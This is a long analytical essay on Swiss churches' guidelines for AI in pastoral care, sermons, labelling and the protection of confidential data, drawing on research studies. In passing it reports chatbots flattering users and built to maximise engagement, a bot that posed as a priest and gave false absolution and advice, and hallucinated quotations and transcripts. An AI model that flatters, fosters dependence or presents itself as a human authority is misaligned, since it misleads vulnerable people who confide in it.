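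Online pastoral care by text message is harder to defend in this way, because the voice is gone too. A counsellor and a chatbot might even send identical replies, but only the counsellor can worry about the person afterwards, suggest a meeting, and answer to her church for what she wrote. These differences matter far more when someone is thinking of suicide than when someone wants help finding a psalm.

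For a housebound person, the value of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. Suppose a parishioner who can no longer leave her flat receives a visit from the pastor every two months and talks to a chatbot on most other days. A visit would be better, but on those days the alternative is usually no company. The danger is that the parish may decide she no longer needs the visits. She also depends on a company that can change or withdraw its product. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, asks in DIZH's *Religious apps and AI* (2026) what use a god in your pocket is if he no longer answers.

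The hardest case for the guideline is someone who confides only in a machine. A man who is ashamed of what he has done may tell a chatbot because it isn't a person he might meet in the village shop. Thomas Schlag, professor of practical theology at the University of Zurich, told Lisa Aeschlimann in *Millionen Menschen suchen online spirituelle Führung, Gebete und Trost* (2025) that people still see the churches as the more personal and trustworthy contact, but that contacting a pastor is a big step. In an interview with the Reformed newspaper reformiert. (2026), he added that AI is available around the clock and endlessly patient, and that church workers often can hardly match that.

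Schlag also thinks it is too simple to say that a chatbot only mirrors its user. He has seen conversations about grief and partnership with a lot of real back-and-forth, and he points out that relationships between people can be very problematic. A woman whose husband ridicules her may well find a program a better listener than he is.

Still, the ashamed man never finds out that another person can know what he did and stay, and no improvement in the program's replies could show him that. For someone who feels guilty, finding this out may be the most important part of telling anyone. The chatbot can help him find words for a first conversation with a person, and one can judge it partly by whether it encourages him to have that conversation. reformiert. mentions a bot called "Chat to Sophia" that refers people affected by domestic violence to places where they can easily get help.

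Fluent replies can also do damage. Aeschlimann describes a television documentary in which a couple who had lost a child asked an "AI pastor" why it had happened to them. The AI suggested that the purpose might have been to give them a deeper sensitivity to life and its fragility. The woman had tears in her eyes and felt that she had been talking to a real person. Most trained pastors would avoid telling bereaved parents that their child's death had a purpose. But some human visitors do say this, so the episode is better evidence of how strongly such answers affect people than of a fault unique to machines.

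The leaflet's first claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. A chatbot can do some of what pastoral workers do, such as listening patiently, asking questions and finding words, but it cannot be a fellow human being who knows the person and stays with them. The guideline is most convincing when someone needs that.

Church workers can use AI to get better at pastoral conversations while still holding those conversations themselves. Spiro Mavrias, who heads the AI project office of the Reformed Church in Zurich, wants pastoral conversations to remain between people, but he offers pastoral workers a training bot that invents situations for them to practise on. Christian Daily International reports that the guidelines ban entering confidential pastoral information into AI systems. Practising with the bot fits with that ban because its cases are fictional.

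### The AI Jesus in Lucerne

In late August 2024 the Peterskapelle, the oldest church in Lucerne, opened "Deus in Machina", an installation that put an AI avatar with the likeness of Jesus in a confessional. The church worked on it with the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts. According to ST Network's *What the Christian mission gains and loses in the age of AI*, the organisers presented it as an experiment in technology and religion, not as pastoral practice. Visitors shared thoughts and questions with the avatar but did not make a confession.

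Marco Schmid, a theologian at the chapel, wanted to see how people would react to an AI Jesus and what they would talk to him about. Schmid explains in CNE.news' *Technology takes over faith* that the team considered making the figure a theologian, another person or a saint before choosing Jesus. This choice made the installation famous, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a visitor moved by the face and name of Jesus might have felt much less if the same program had been presented as a counselling service.

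ST Network reports more than 900 conversations in two months, while CNE.news reports over a thousand people. Both say that about two-thirds called the experience spiritual, which Schmid took to mean that they had a positive religious moment. Others saw the installation as blasphemy.

Two-thirds is a striking share, but visitors who agree to enter a confessional and talk to an AI Jesus are probably more curious and open than the average churchgoer. The old chapel may also have contributed, since people describe sitting alone in a quiet church as spiritual too. To separate these influences, the organisers would have needed a comparison group, such as visitors who talked to a human in the same confessional. The installation did show that people can have a spiritual experience without a human partner. This does not contradict the second guideline, which is about relationships, because people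 can have a spiritual experience without a relationship, for example when they are alone on a mountain.

### Sacraments and blessings

The German Catholic bishops have ruled out sacraments administered by AI, the step that the Lucerne organisers avoided. They did so at their assembly in Fulda on 30 September 2026, as Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* reports. Sacraments are rites, such as baptism, the Eucharist and confession, in which Catholics believe that God acts through visible signs. Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich said that a sacramental event takes place only between one human being and another, "and never between human and machine".

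The bishops were restating existing doctrine. In Catholic teaching only a priest can absolve someone from sins, so an absolution from a chatbot has no effect, however well worded, just as one from a layman has none. In 2024 Catholic Answers, a Christian website, had already launched a chatbot called Father Justin, presented as a grey-bearded man in a cassock. It absolved users of their sins and, as Aeschlimann recounts, wrongly told a journalist that in an emergency one could baptise a baby with the sports drink Gatorade. The operators stopped presenting it as a priest the day after its debut.

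Better software would have avoided the mistake about Gatorade, but it could not have made the absolution valid. The German bishops have no authority over Swiss dioceses, but the same doctrine applies there. It allows a Catholic to use a chatbot to prepare for confession and then go to a priest. Marx thought the success of AI could even bring out the Church's strengths, such as standing by people in need, comforting mourners and celebrating feasts.

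Protestants have more room for disagreement, especially about blessings, which do not depend on a priest. In chrismon's *Ein Roboter, der Segen spricht*, the theologian Stefanie Schardien answers "it depends" when considering whether a robot's blessing is soulless. In 2022, a robot called BlessU-2 blessed visitors to Zurich at the push of a button. Schlag regards such machines as gimmicks. Elsewhere, machines have done more than give blessings. UZH News' *Digital religions* mentions an avatar that a Reformed church in Nuremberg tried out as a priest, and a robot called Mindar that preaches at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto.

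A Protestant could argue that the words of a blessing are God's promise and remain true whoever or whatever speaks them, so a recording or a robot could bless. A pastor who lays her hand on someone's head at a confirmation adds a gesture from one person to another. The second guideline gives churches a reason to keep that gesture even if they do not consider a robot's blessing invalid. The five signatories could therefore agree on the guideline's wording while disagreeing about what makes a rite effective.

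### Who turns to a chatbot

Réformés.ch presented a survey of Reformed pastors in French-speaking Switzerland in which about half of respondents habitually used AI for biblical research, but 90% never used it for spiritual accompaniment. This suggests that few pastors need persuading to keep AI out of spiritual accompaniment. Pastors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, so the share of all pastors who habitually use it for research could be lower. The 90% figure is more reliable, because this bias would have reduced it.

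But the survey covers only what church workers do. Their parishioners can talk to a chatbot about a divorce or a diagnosis without the pastor knowing. Schlag and his colleagues are asking students at the University of Zurich how much they use AI for life's big questions, and he told reformiert. that a considerable share form something close to a relationship with it. He expects that people may use the church less for such conversations.

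A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A guideline that only kept pastors from using chatbots in pastoral care would therefore miss most of this use. The churches also need people who can talk with teenagers about the AI companions they already have.

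idw's *Große „Kirche und KI“-Studie* (2026) presents a German survey of more than 7,000 church members and employees that examined, among other things, the potential and limits of digital pastoral care. Its director, Holger Sievert of Macromedia University, concludes that churches now use generative AI but lack a strategy and targeted training.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. This correlation is consistent with the second claim, that people come to harm when a chatbot replaces a person, but does not prove it. Lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend, or a third circumstance, such as a move to a new town or a long illness, could lead both to loneliness and to more time with a chatbot. All three explanations may be true at once, and a survey that questions people at one point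 in time cannot distinguish between them.

The figures also suggest that most young people who use AI companions have friends. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, more than three-quarters of the companion users would still have one. In chrismon's *Warum verlieben sich Menschen in eine Künstliche Intelligenz?*, the social psychologist Jessica Szczuka likewise reports finding that loneliness is not the main motive for romantic relationships with chatbots.

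Experiments can provide better evidence about causes, because researchers randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues used this method in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The effect seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. But the comparison was with a short conversation, not a friendship. The researchers also measured how lonely people felt at the time, so those who felt less lonely after a quarter of an hour could still have lonelier lives five years later.

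Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a small daily minimum, so on the point that worries the churches most, the experiment also shows only a correlation, with the same three possible explanations as in the Gallup study.

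The most favourable result comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), in which Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. Of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, about half used it for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among the users, clearly more than in the waiting group. The trial did not test whether a therapist, or a weekly visit from a kind neighbour, would have helped more. Staff also monitored the conversations, which nobody does for a lonely person using an ordinary chatbot.

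These experiments do not support the claim that people generally come to harm when a chatbot stands in for a person, and for some people, over some weeks, it helps. The concern about heavy use is reasonable but unproven, and commercial incentives strengthen it. Aeschlimann notes that the algorithms behind religious chatbots are designed mainly to keep users and sell subscriptions, whereas a pastor usually hopes that a grieving widower will eventually need fewer visits. Evangelical Focus' *Artificial intelligence is not just another resource* quotes Christian technology experts who warn of "intense flattery" and "pseudo-relationships". A parish could reasonably ask whether someone sees more or fewer people than before they started using a chatbot.

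### Preparing a sermon

According to the third guideline, which turns from what people receive to what they become, nobody can delegate personal formation. Taken literally, this is almost a truism, because a student cannot become patient by having someone else practise patience. The guideline becomes useful when readers look for tasks that form the person who does them. A parish secretary who has a program format the newsletter loses little. Sermon preparation is less clear-cut because it mixes routine work with work that shapes the preacher.

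Sermon preparation begins with looking up parallel passages, the meaning of a Greek word and what earlier interpreters thought. A preacher can hand over much of this search to AI, just as earlier preachers used printed concordances, which list where each word occurs in the Bible. But unlike a concordance, a chatbot can invent verses. Bobby Gruenewald, the founder of the Bible app YouVersion, warns in *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026) that chatbots do not quote the Bible reliably and could change people's understanding of it over time. Renate Kortheuer-Schüring reports in *Predigen mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* that when the program reversed the kiss of Judas in the sermon from Heligoland, the pastor caught the error because she knew the story, and the program apologised at once.

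The sources a chatbot selects can also be skewed. One of Schlag's colleagues asked a chatbot for theological literature on a topic, and it listed only American theologians of the late nineteenth century, with a clearly evangelical slant. A lay preacher, unlike one with a theological education, may not notice this and may assume that the list represents the whole field.

A program can also help order material. Schlag had ChatGPT list arguments for and against celebrating the Lord's Supper online. He knew most of them already, found a few interesting, and used the list to check his own preparation. He cares most about when a preacher starts to think for himself, which he wants to happen as early as possible. This is a better rule than a fixed list of permitted steps. A pastor who has worked on a text for two days can ask for an outline and question it, but if he starts from the outline, he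 may never find out what he would have thought.

The third guideline gives pastors most reason to keep the step of interpretation for themselves. Schlag calls the sermon the most creative act of the pastor's office and considers writing it the least suitable use of AI in the church. He argues that machine-written sermons lack personal experience and tend to smooth over the conflicts that a preacher has to face. When he and his colleagues had ChatGPT produce texts and images about loving one's neighbour, the results showed a harmonious world far from reality, and they had to ask again several times. Newer models may be better at showing conflict, particularly if the user asks for it, but a pastor who receives a finished interpretation still has not had to decide how she must respond to the text.

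Mavrias accepts AI as a writing aid if it adds real value, such as a more beautiful phrase or more time for people in the parish. Saving time could bring the two guidelines into conflict. If a program saves a pastor four hours on Saturday and she spends them visiting the sick, her parish gains her bodily presence, but she loses some of her own formation. The guidelines do not rank the two. Using an AI-generated outline for Sunday's sermon seems a small loss in a week with a funeral and a parishioner in intensive care, but it would be a larger one as a weekly habit.

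One can object that a sermon exists for the congregation, not for the preacher's development. Luther published model sermons for pastors who could not write good ones, and congregations were probably better off for them. By the same reasoning, a congregation should not have to listen to the pastor's own sermon if a generated one would comfort and instruct them more. The objection has force where the alternative is a bad sermon or none. But Luther had interpreted the texts himself and took responsibility for his sermons. Only the pastor who preaches a generated sermon can take responsibility for it, and she can do so honestly only if she has worked through it.

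*Was würde Jesus zu KI-Predigten sagen?* (2026), a column prompted by a survey in which most pastors worked with AI, imagines the apostle Peter in prison asking ChatGPT for his defence speech because he knows the scriptures less well than the theologians. In the Book of Acts, his judges are astonished that uneducated men speak so boldly, an effect that a better-crafted speech would have spoiled. Most Sunday sermons carry less weight, but listeners still tend to assume that the preacher means what she says. Under guidelines that the Protestant regional church of Hanover issued in July (Landeskirche Hannovers, 2026), sermon aids should explain which passages AI generated and whether someone checked them theologically.

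### What people lose when they delegate thinking

The third guideline has more support from research on learning than the second has from research on loneliness. In the clearest study, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or without AI. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the unaided exam that followed. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss.

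Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations retained much more than those who had it write the code.

Writing an essay is somewhat like preparing a sermon. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small and the essays did not matter to the writers, unlike a sermon that a pastor has to deliver to people she knows.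 Still, a preacher who cannot remember her sermon a few hours after giving it has probably not learned much from it.

Experienced people can apparently lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Before AI assistance came into regular use, the doctors found such growths in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop.

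These results suggest that in church training, the same tool can be suitable for a pastor of thirty years and harmful for a student. A student who uses it to polish a sermon, as the pastor does, may miss the practice he needs to learn to write one himself. *Seminaries must balance AI's potential with the risk of bypassing genuine formation*, published by Christian Daily International, quotes educators who have this concern about theological colleges. A college could follow the Turkish example and let students use AI that asks questions and gives hints, but have them write their first sermons unaided.

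The issue arises in a lighter form in confirmation classes, where, according to reformiert., teachers like to use AI to turn a lesson into a modern song or a comic. This saves the teacher time and may hold the class's attention. But if the teenagers are supposed to put their own belief or doubt into words and a program writes the verses, the program has done the exercise for them.

All these studies measured skills and knowledge, not courage, mercy or faith, so they don't establish that character suffers in the same way. Schlag offers one reason to think it might. He told Aeschlimann that chatbots have no real experience of life and do not contradict their users, although contradiction matters for personal development. Developers can build a program that disagrees with its user, so this criticism applies more to common products than to the technology. But a user can close such a program when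 the disagreement becomes unpleasant, and it is harder to leave a confirmation class or avoid a brother.

### Protecting children without excluding them

Children, who have the most personal formation still ahead of them, also have the least power over the products they use. Two days after the Swiss guidelines appeared, the Evangelical Church in Germany announced an initiative called "KI kindgerecht!" ("Child-Appropriate AI!"). Its partners include the secretariat of the German Bishops' Conference and Seitenstark, a network of websites for children. Christian Daily International's *German churches launch initiative calling for child-appropriate AI standards* (2026) reports that the organisers were responding to 56 recommendations issued in June by a federal expert commission on protecting young people online.

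The partners plan a code of conduct for interactive AI systems that children use. *Kirchen starten Initiative für kindgerechte KI* (2026) lists the code's five principles as safety, children's rights, age-appropriate participation, data protection and human control. The partners also plan quality standards for providers and educational institutions. They want legislators to set binding rules for providers and increase support for media education, so that children, parents and teachers learn to handle AI.

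Bishop Georg Bätzing, who chairs the bishops' media commission, said that parents must not carry the responsibility alone. The Protestant church president Dorothee Wüst wanted children to be neither left alone nor excluded in the digital world. Their position is more demanding than a ban, because a child who may use a chatbot for homework needs one that helps without doing the exercise for her. The Turkish experiment suggests that developers can build such a chatbot. But they have little commercial reason to do so if children and parents prefer one that gives the answer, which is a good argument for the binding rules the initiative wants. A parish can still decide which parts of its confirmation class to do without a chatbot.

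## Checking what is true and protecting what is confided

Churches mostly use AI for routine work. More than 60% of pastors in Germany now use it, mainly to write texts and less often for research or translation, according to survey results in Ellert's article. Two of the Swiss guidelines apply to this work. The fifth, "Truth needs checking and transparency", covers how a parish handles AI-generated text. The seventh, "People are more than their data", covers how a parish handles information about people, including what it types into a chatbot.

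### Why a fluent answer can be false

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns how texts tend to continue, and it learns recurring patterns best. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of a parish notice recur in millions of documents, while the year a village chapel got its second bell may appear in one document or in none. If asked for that year, the model can still produce a well-formed sentence with a plausible date, which may be wrong.

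Adam Kalai and colleagues quantify this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure can then expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% sure.

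OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. One answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined to answer about half the questions and got almost as many right (22%) but far fewer wrong (26%).

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested chatbots that ordinary people use and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, including the Swiss SRF, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and assessed more than 3,000 answers. They found major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death.

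The journalists used free versions from the spring of 2025, so 20% is probably too high for the best models now. The figure also can't be applied directly to a parish newsletter, because the risk of a mistake depends on the task. A chatbot that rewrites a notice using the secretary's facts has fewer opportunities to go wrong than one that has to find the facts itself. But a question about the parish's history may be harder than one about the pope, because the model has had so little online material about the parish to learn from.

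Checking individual facts would also miss the smoothing over of conflicts that Schlag criticises in machine-written sermons. For example, a summary of a quarrel over selling the rectory could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the arguments made by the side that lost the vote.

### Checking and labelling are separate duties

The fifth guideline calls for both checking, which establishes whether a text is right, and transparency, which lets readers know that AI helped to make it. If an AI-generated funeral notice gives the wrong time, labeling it as AI-generated won't help mourners arrive on time. They would have little reason to complain about a notice that the parish had checked but not labeled. USCCB's *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity*, a list from the Catholic bishops of the United States, separates the two, with one step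 on defending truth and another on transparency and accountability.

The July guidelines of the Landeskirche Hannovers give an example of each. Editors should check the facts in a press release worded by AI before publishing it, and a parish newsletter should include a notice if AI helped make its pictures.

Someone who knows the subject has to do the checking. Ellert mentions the journalist Michael Voß, who publishes a new AI-written Bible reflection on his website every day and reads each one for mistakes first. A checker in a parish office would compare every name, date, number and quotation with a source other than the chatbot. In the SEA's leaflet for congregations, Wolf and colleagues suggest using AI models that disclose their sources. That is good advice if somebody opens the sources, since nearly a third of the answers in the broadcasters' test had serious sourcing problems.

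### When readers need a label

The guideline's headline does not specify which texts need a label. A workable test is whether readers who did not know AI was used would be misled about something that matters to them.

A parish office might use a program to translate a notice about new service times into Portuguese. Nobody reads such a notice as a personal statement, so leaving out a label would hardly be dishonest. A line saying that the translation is automatic and that the German text takes precedence would still be useful, because readers would then know to consult the German if a sentence makes no sense. The parish should certainly add this line if nobody in the office can read Portuguese to check the translation.

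Whether an AI image deceives people depends on what it seems to record. An AI drawing of a candle deceives no one, but a lifelike picture of children laughing in the parish garden does if the children do not exist. In an appeal for donations, such a picture could cost people money. Hanover's practice of adding a note to AI images in the newsletter is easier to follow than this distinction, but it treats both kinds of image the same way.

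A sermon is a harder case because the preacher speaks in her own name. When she says that she has often doubted a promise in the Bible, her listeners take it as testimony. If a program wrote that sentence and it is not true of her, she should delete it, because labelling it as AI-written would not fix the problem. If the program only found a parallel passage, mentioning this would tell the congregation about as little as listing the commentaries she consulted. She should tell them she used AI when they would otherwise credit her with an idea or a structure that she took from it unchanged.

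The case for labelling AI is clearest when someone might think they are talking to a person. Christiane Tietz, president of the Protestant church in Hesse and Nassau, can imagine AI as a companion at night, outside office hours, but only if it is labelled as AI and refers people in real distress to human help.

Wolf and colleagues note that Swiss law, as of 2025, did not require AI content to be labelled outside academic work, and they recommend labelling it for ethical reasons. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires a publisher to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The German diocese of Augsburg has tied its rules to this article. According to fxneumann's weekly review of church data protection, *Bayernoffensive* (2026), an order in force since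 1 October defines the diocese's mission as a matter of public interest within the meaning of the Act.

Under the Act, a publisher who checks a text and takes responsibility for it does not have to label it. The Swiss wording calls for both checking and transparency. Read strictly, that is more than European law requires, and more than readers need for a notice about service times.

### What labels do to trust

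Churches might hope that openness about AI will earn them trust. The experiments suggest that it usually costs some.

For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues had 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. They told some readers that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Readers in the AI group found the sermon less credible. In a larger experiment published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label "AI-generated" lowered people's belief in a headline whether it was true or false, and whether a human or a machine had written it. The label "false" lowered belief about three times as much.

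*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI. Those who disclosed their use, such as a professor who used AI for grading, were trusted less than those who kept quiet. Those exposed by someone else were trusted even less.

A parish secretary who cares only about keeping people's trust therefore has a reason to stay silent as long as she expects nobody to find out. Because honesty is not reliably rewarded, the fifth guideline needs a moral basis: people are entitled to know what they are reading.

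The wording of a label can reduce the loss of trust it causes. Altay and Gilardi found that readers were sceptical largely because they took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had done everything without supervision. A label such as "Translated by machine, checked by Ana Pereira" corrects that assumption and gives readers someone to contact. It is less certain to restore trust in a sermon. Jackson's readers doubted the AI sermon because they thought a program was less able to think and feel than a person.

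### The ban on entering confidences

The guidelines ban entering information covered by pastoral confidentiality into any AI system, according to Christian Daily International. Pastoral confidentiality is the duty of church workers to keep secret what people confide to them in pastoral care. The ban is the most concrete of the guidelines' known rules, and it applies even if the church worker means well, chooses settings carefully or pays for a subscription.

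Suppose a pastor visits a widow and then pastes her notes from the visit into an online chatbot to get help with a letter. The text travels to the provider's computers, which may well be in the United States. Encryption protects it on the way, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can work on it. An outside company then has what the widow confided, whatever happens to the text afterwards.

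The provider then stores the conversation, which also appears in the account's history. If the parish shares one login, the secretary and the youth worker can read it there. How long the provider keeps the text depends on the company and the settings. Under terms it introduced in autumn 2025, Anthropic can keep a private customer's chats for up to five years if the customer lets the company train on them.

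Employees or contractors may read some conversations to check quality or look for abuse. In 2025, Google told users in the privacy notice for its Gemini app not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Providers may also use the text to train later models, especially text from private accounts, because business contracts commonly exclude this. Researchers have shown that models can sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training data, including names and telephone numbers. One widow's story is very unlikely to resurface this way, but the pastor cannot remove it from a model that has been trained on it.

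The data may also become evidence in court. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The requirement to preserve new chats ended that September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same summer that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer, and that a lawsuit could force the company to hand them over.

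fxneumann cites a study that found various AI providers sharing data with third parties. fxneumann also calls "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without their employer's approval) a big problem.

A good business contract rules out several of these steps, but it cannot undo the transfer, and the pastor can rarely tell which of the other steps have taken place.

### The law that already applies

Swiss law protected what people confide to clergy long before the guidelines did. Article 321 of the Criminal Code lists clergy first among the professionals, including lawyers and doctors, who commit an offence if they reveal a secret they learned through their work. The duty continues after retirement and extends to the professionals' assistants, which would include a parish secretary who types a pastor's letters. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine, and prosecutors act only if the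 injured person files a complaint. Disclosure is allowed if the person concerned consents or a supervisory authority gives written permission.

Whether pasting notes into a chatbot amounts to "revealing" them is debatable. Swiss lawyers have long debated whether professionals may treat a cloud provider as an auxiliary. A company that works under a strict contract and never looks at the text has a better claim to that role than the maker of a free app. Article 321 also requires intent, so a pastor who knows that outsiders might read her notes and accepts that risk is in a worse position than one who believed the program ran on her own laptop.

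It is also unclear who counts as "clergy". A volunteer who visits the sick probably does not. The revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since 1 September 2023, covers some of the people left out. Under Article 62, anyone who deliberately discloses secret personal data learned in a profession that requires such knowledge can be fined up to 250,000 francs. This can apply to a free church's paid counsellor even if she is not ordained.

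The same Act classes information on a person's health, religious views and private sphere as sensitive. Article 9 lets an organisation hand data to an outside processor only if no duty of confidentiality forbids it. A contract with the provider can be enough for ordinary membership data, but it may not help with a pastoral conversation, where the duty of secrecy comes first.

The federal Act applies to private bodies, including free churches, and to federal authorities. Churches with public-law status come under cantonal law, so their parish councils need to check their own canton's rules first. In Zurich, according to datenschutz.ch, the website of the canton's data protection commissioner, the Reformed, Roman Catholic and Christian Catholic churches are subject to the cantonal information and data protection law and to a church data protection regulation. These churches may process and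 exchange data for church tasks, even with churches of other confessions, as long as they observe the duty of secrecy. People can have their data blocked.

Both bodies of law protect the person who confided, and a church should not use that protection against her. In Germany, the large churches run their own data protection supervision and courts. Kerstin Claus, the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse, has reported that survivors find the obstacles they meet there retraumatising. According to fxneumann (2026), in *Wege und Linien*, she wants the government to press the churches to allow access to the state's data protection law.

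### Why removing the name is not enough

A careful pastor might delete the widow's name before she pastes the notes. In an invented example, a parish has 1,500 members, including 24 women aged 80 to 83, ten of whom had a living husband at New Year. If 8% of husbands of that age die within a year, about 2% die in any three months, so the parish can expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 new widows in this age group each spring. In most years, no woman in the group will be widowed in spring. If one is, there is about a 90% chance that she is the only one.

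The description "a woman in her early eighties, widowed this spring" is therefore almost enough to identify her. The rest of the notes record that she felt relieved when her husband died and is ashamed of it, and anyone in the village who saw them would know who she was. A stranger would need a little longer, but could work it out from the online death notices and the parish, which the pastor's account reveals.

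Combinations of harmless facts can identify people in large populations too. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. Language models have since made it much easier to work out personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models posts from the online forum Reddit and had them infer details such as place of residence, income and sex. The best model was right on its first guess in up to 85% of cases.

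The Landeskirche Hannovers tells its staff to collect only necessary data and to anonymise it wherever possible. Anonymising works well for concert attendance statistics, but it is difficult with a pastoral story, because the details that make the story worth telling also identify the person. The pastor would do better to leave the widow out. She can ask the AI a general question, such as what writers on grief say about relief after a long illness, and then write the letter herself.

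### The Evangelical Alliance's list

In 2025 the SEA had given congregations a stricter rule of its own, that sensitive data must not go to AI, whether in a question or in an attached document. The rule appears in a leaflet by Wolf and colleagues, which gives address lists, names, dates of birth, telephone numbers, email addresses and financial reports as examples. The leaflet condenses a working paper that the SEA supported. When the paper came out in March 2025, the SEA's president, Beat Ungricht, said that churches could deal with AI now or wait until it overran them, according to Jesus.ch's *Zwischen Enthusiasmus und Schwarzmalerei*.

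| | SEA leaflet (2025) | Joint guidelines (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must stay out | sensitive data, with names, contact details and finances as examples | information under pastoral confidentiality |
| A list of choir members | may not go in | outside the reported rule |
| The widow's story without her name | not among the examples | may not go in |
| Labelling | sensible for ethical reasons | "transparency" as a principle |

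The leaflet covers far more of a church's paperwork, but its examples are mostly identifiers, so a reader who follows them literally might think the story is safe because it names no one. The joint rule is based on the relationship in which someone said something. It protects the story in any form and leaves the choir list to data protection law.

The leaflet is also hard to reconcile with some of its own suggestions for using AI in a church, which include rota planning and transcription. A secretary can plan a rota with numbers and replace them with names afterwards. But if people address each other by name in a meeting, those names are hard to remove from the recording before a program has transcribed it.

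### A model on the parish's own computer

The word "any" in the joint rule covers even systems that send no data to anyone. A parish can download a small language model and run it on a good office computer without an internet connection. One example is the smaller version of Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. When a model runs this way, no company receives the data, so no company can store it, have reviewers read it, train on it or face a court order over it.

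With an offline model, a colleague may still open the chat history, a backup may copy it to the cloud, or a thief may take the parish computer. Hackers also target churches. In October, the news site that published Kenny's article on the guidelines reported attacks on two South Korean megachurches that may have exposed members' data. But notes in a word processor, which the rule permits, carry the same risks. A pastor whose notes synchronise with an American cloud service takes a greater risk than a colleague who uses an offline model to tidy up his.

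One can defend the ban on local models by saying that the widow spoke to a person and did not agree to have a machine process her grief. Some people would mind that, but few would mind a spelling checker, and many spelling checkers now use language models. Email and office programs also increasingly summarise messages and suggest replies automatically. If a parishioner writes to her pastor about her divorce and his mail program summarises the message, confidential information has entered an AI system before he reads it. Read literally, the rule requires church offices to check the settings of the software they already have, which is probably more useful than warning staff about ChatGPT again.

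### Automatic transcription

A pastor could use a transcription program to dictate notes in the car or to record the conversation itself. To record it, she needs the other person's consent in any case, because Article 179ter of the Criminal Code makes it an offence even for a participant to record a private conversation secretly. A recording also captures much more than notes would, including the widow's voice, her crying and whatever she says about her son, who has not consented.

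The fifth guideline applies here too, because such programs make errors. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested a widely used transcription program from OpenAI. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and the program invented text more often for people with a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. Newer programs may make fewer of these errors, but people in grief also pause for a long time. An invented sentence in a pastoral file is worse than one in the minutes of the building committee, because the only person who could correct it will normally never see it.

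These reasons support the ban where transcription merely saves the pastor time, but less clearly where the program makes the conversation possible. A parishioner who has lost her hearing may need live captions on a phone to follow what a visitor says. An asylum seeker may share no language with the hospital chaplain, and the nearest interpreter may be a cousin he wants to keep the matter from. For him, a translation program could be the more confidential choice.

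### The case for a narrower rule

A narrower rule might permit confidential information in an AI system if the church has approved the system, no outsider can read or reuse the data, and the person concerned has agreed for a purpose of their own. This would fit Article 321, which allows disclosure with consent, and would permit the captions and the translation.

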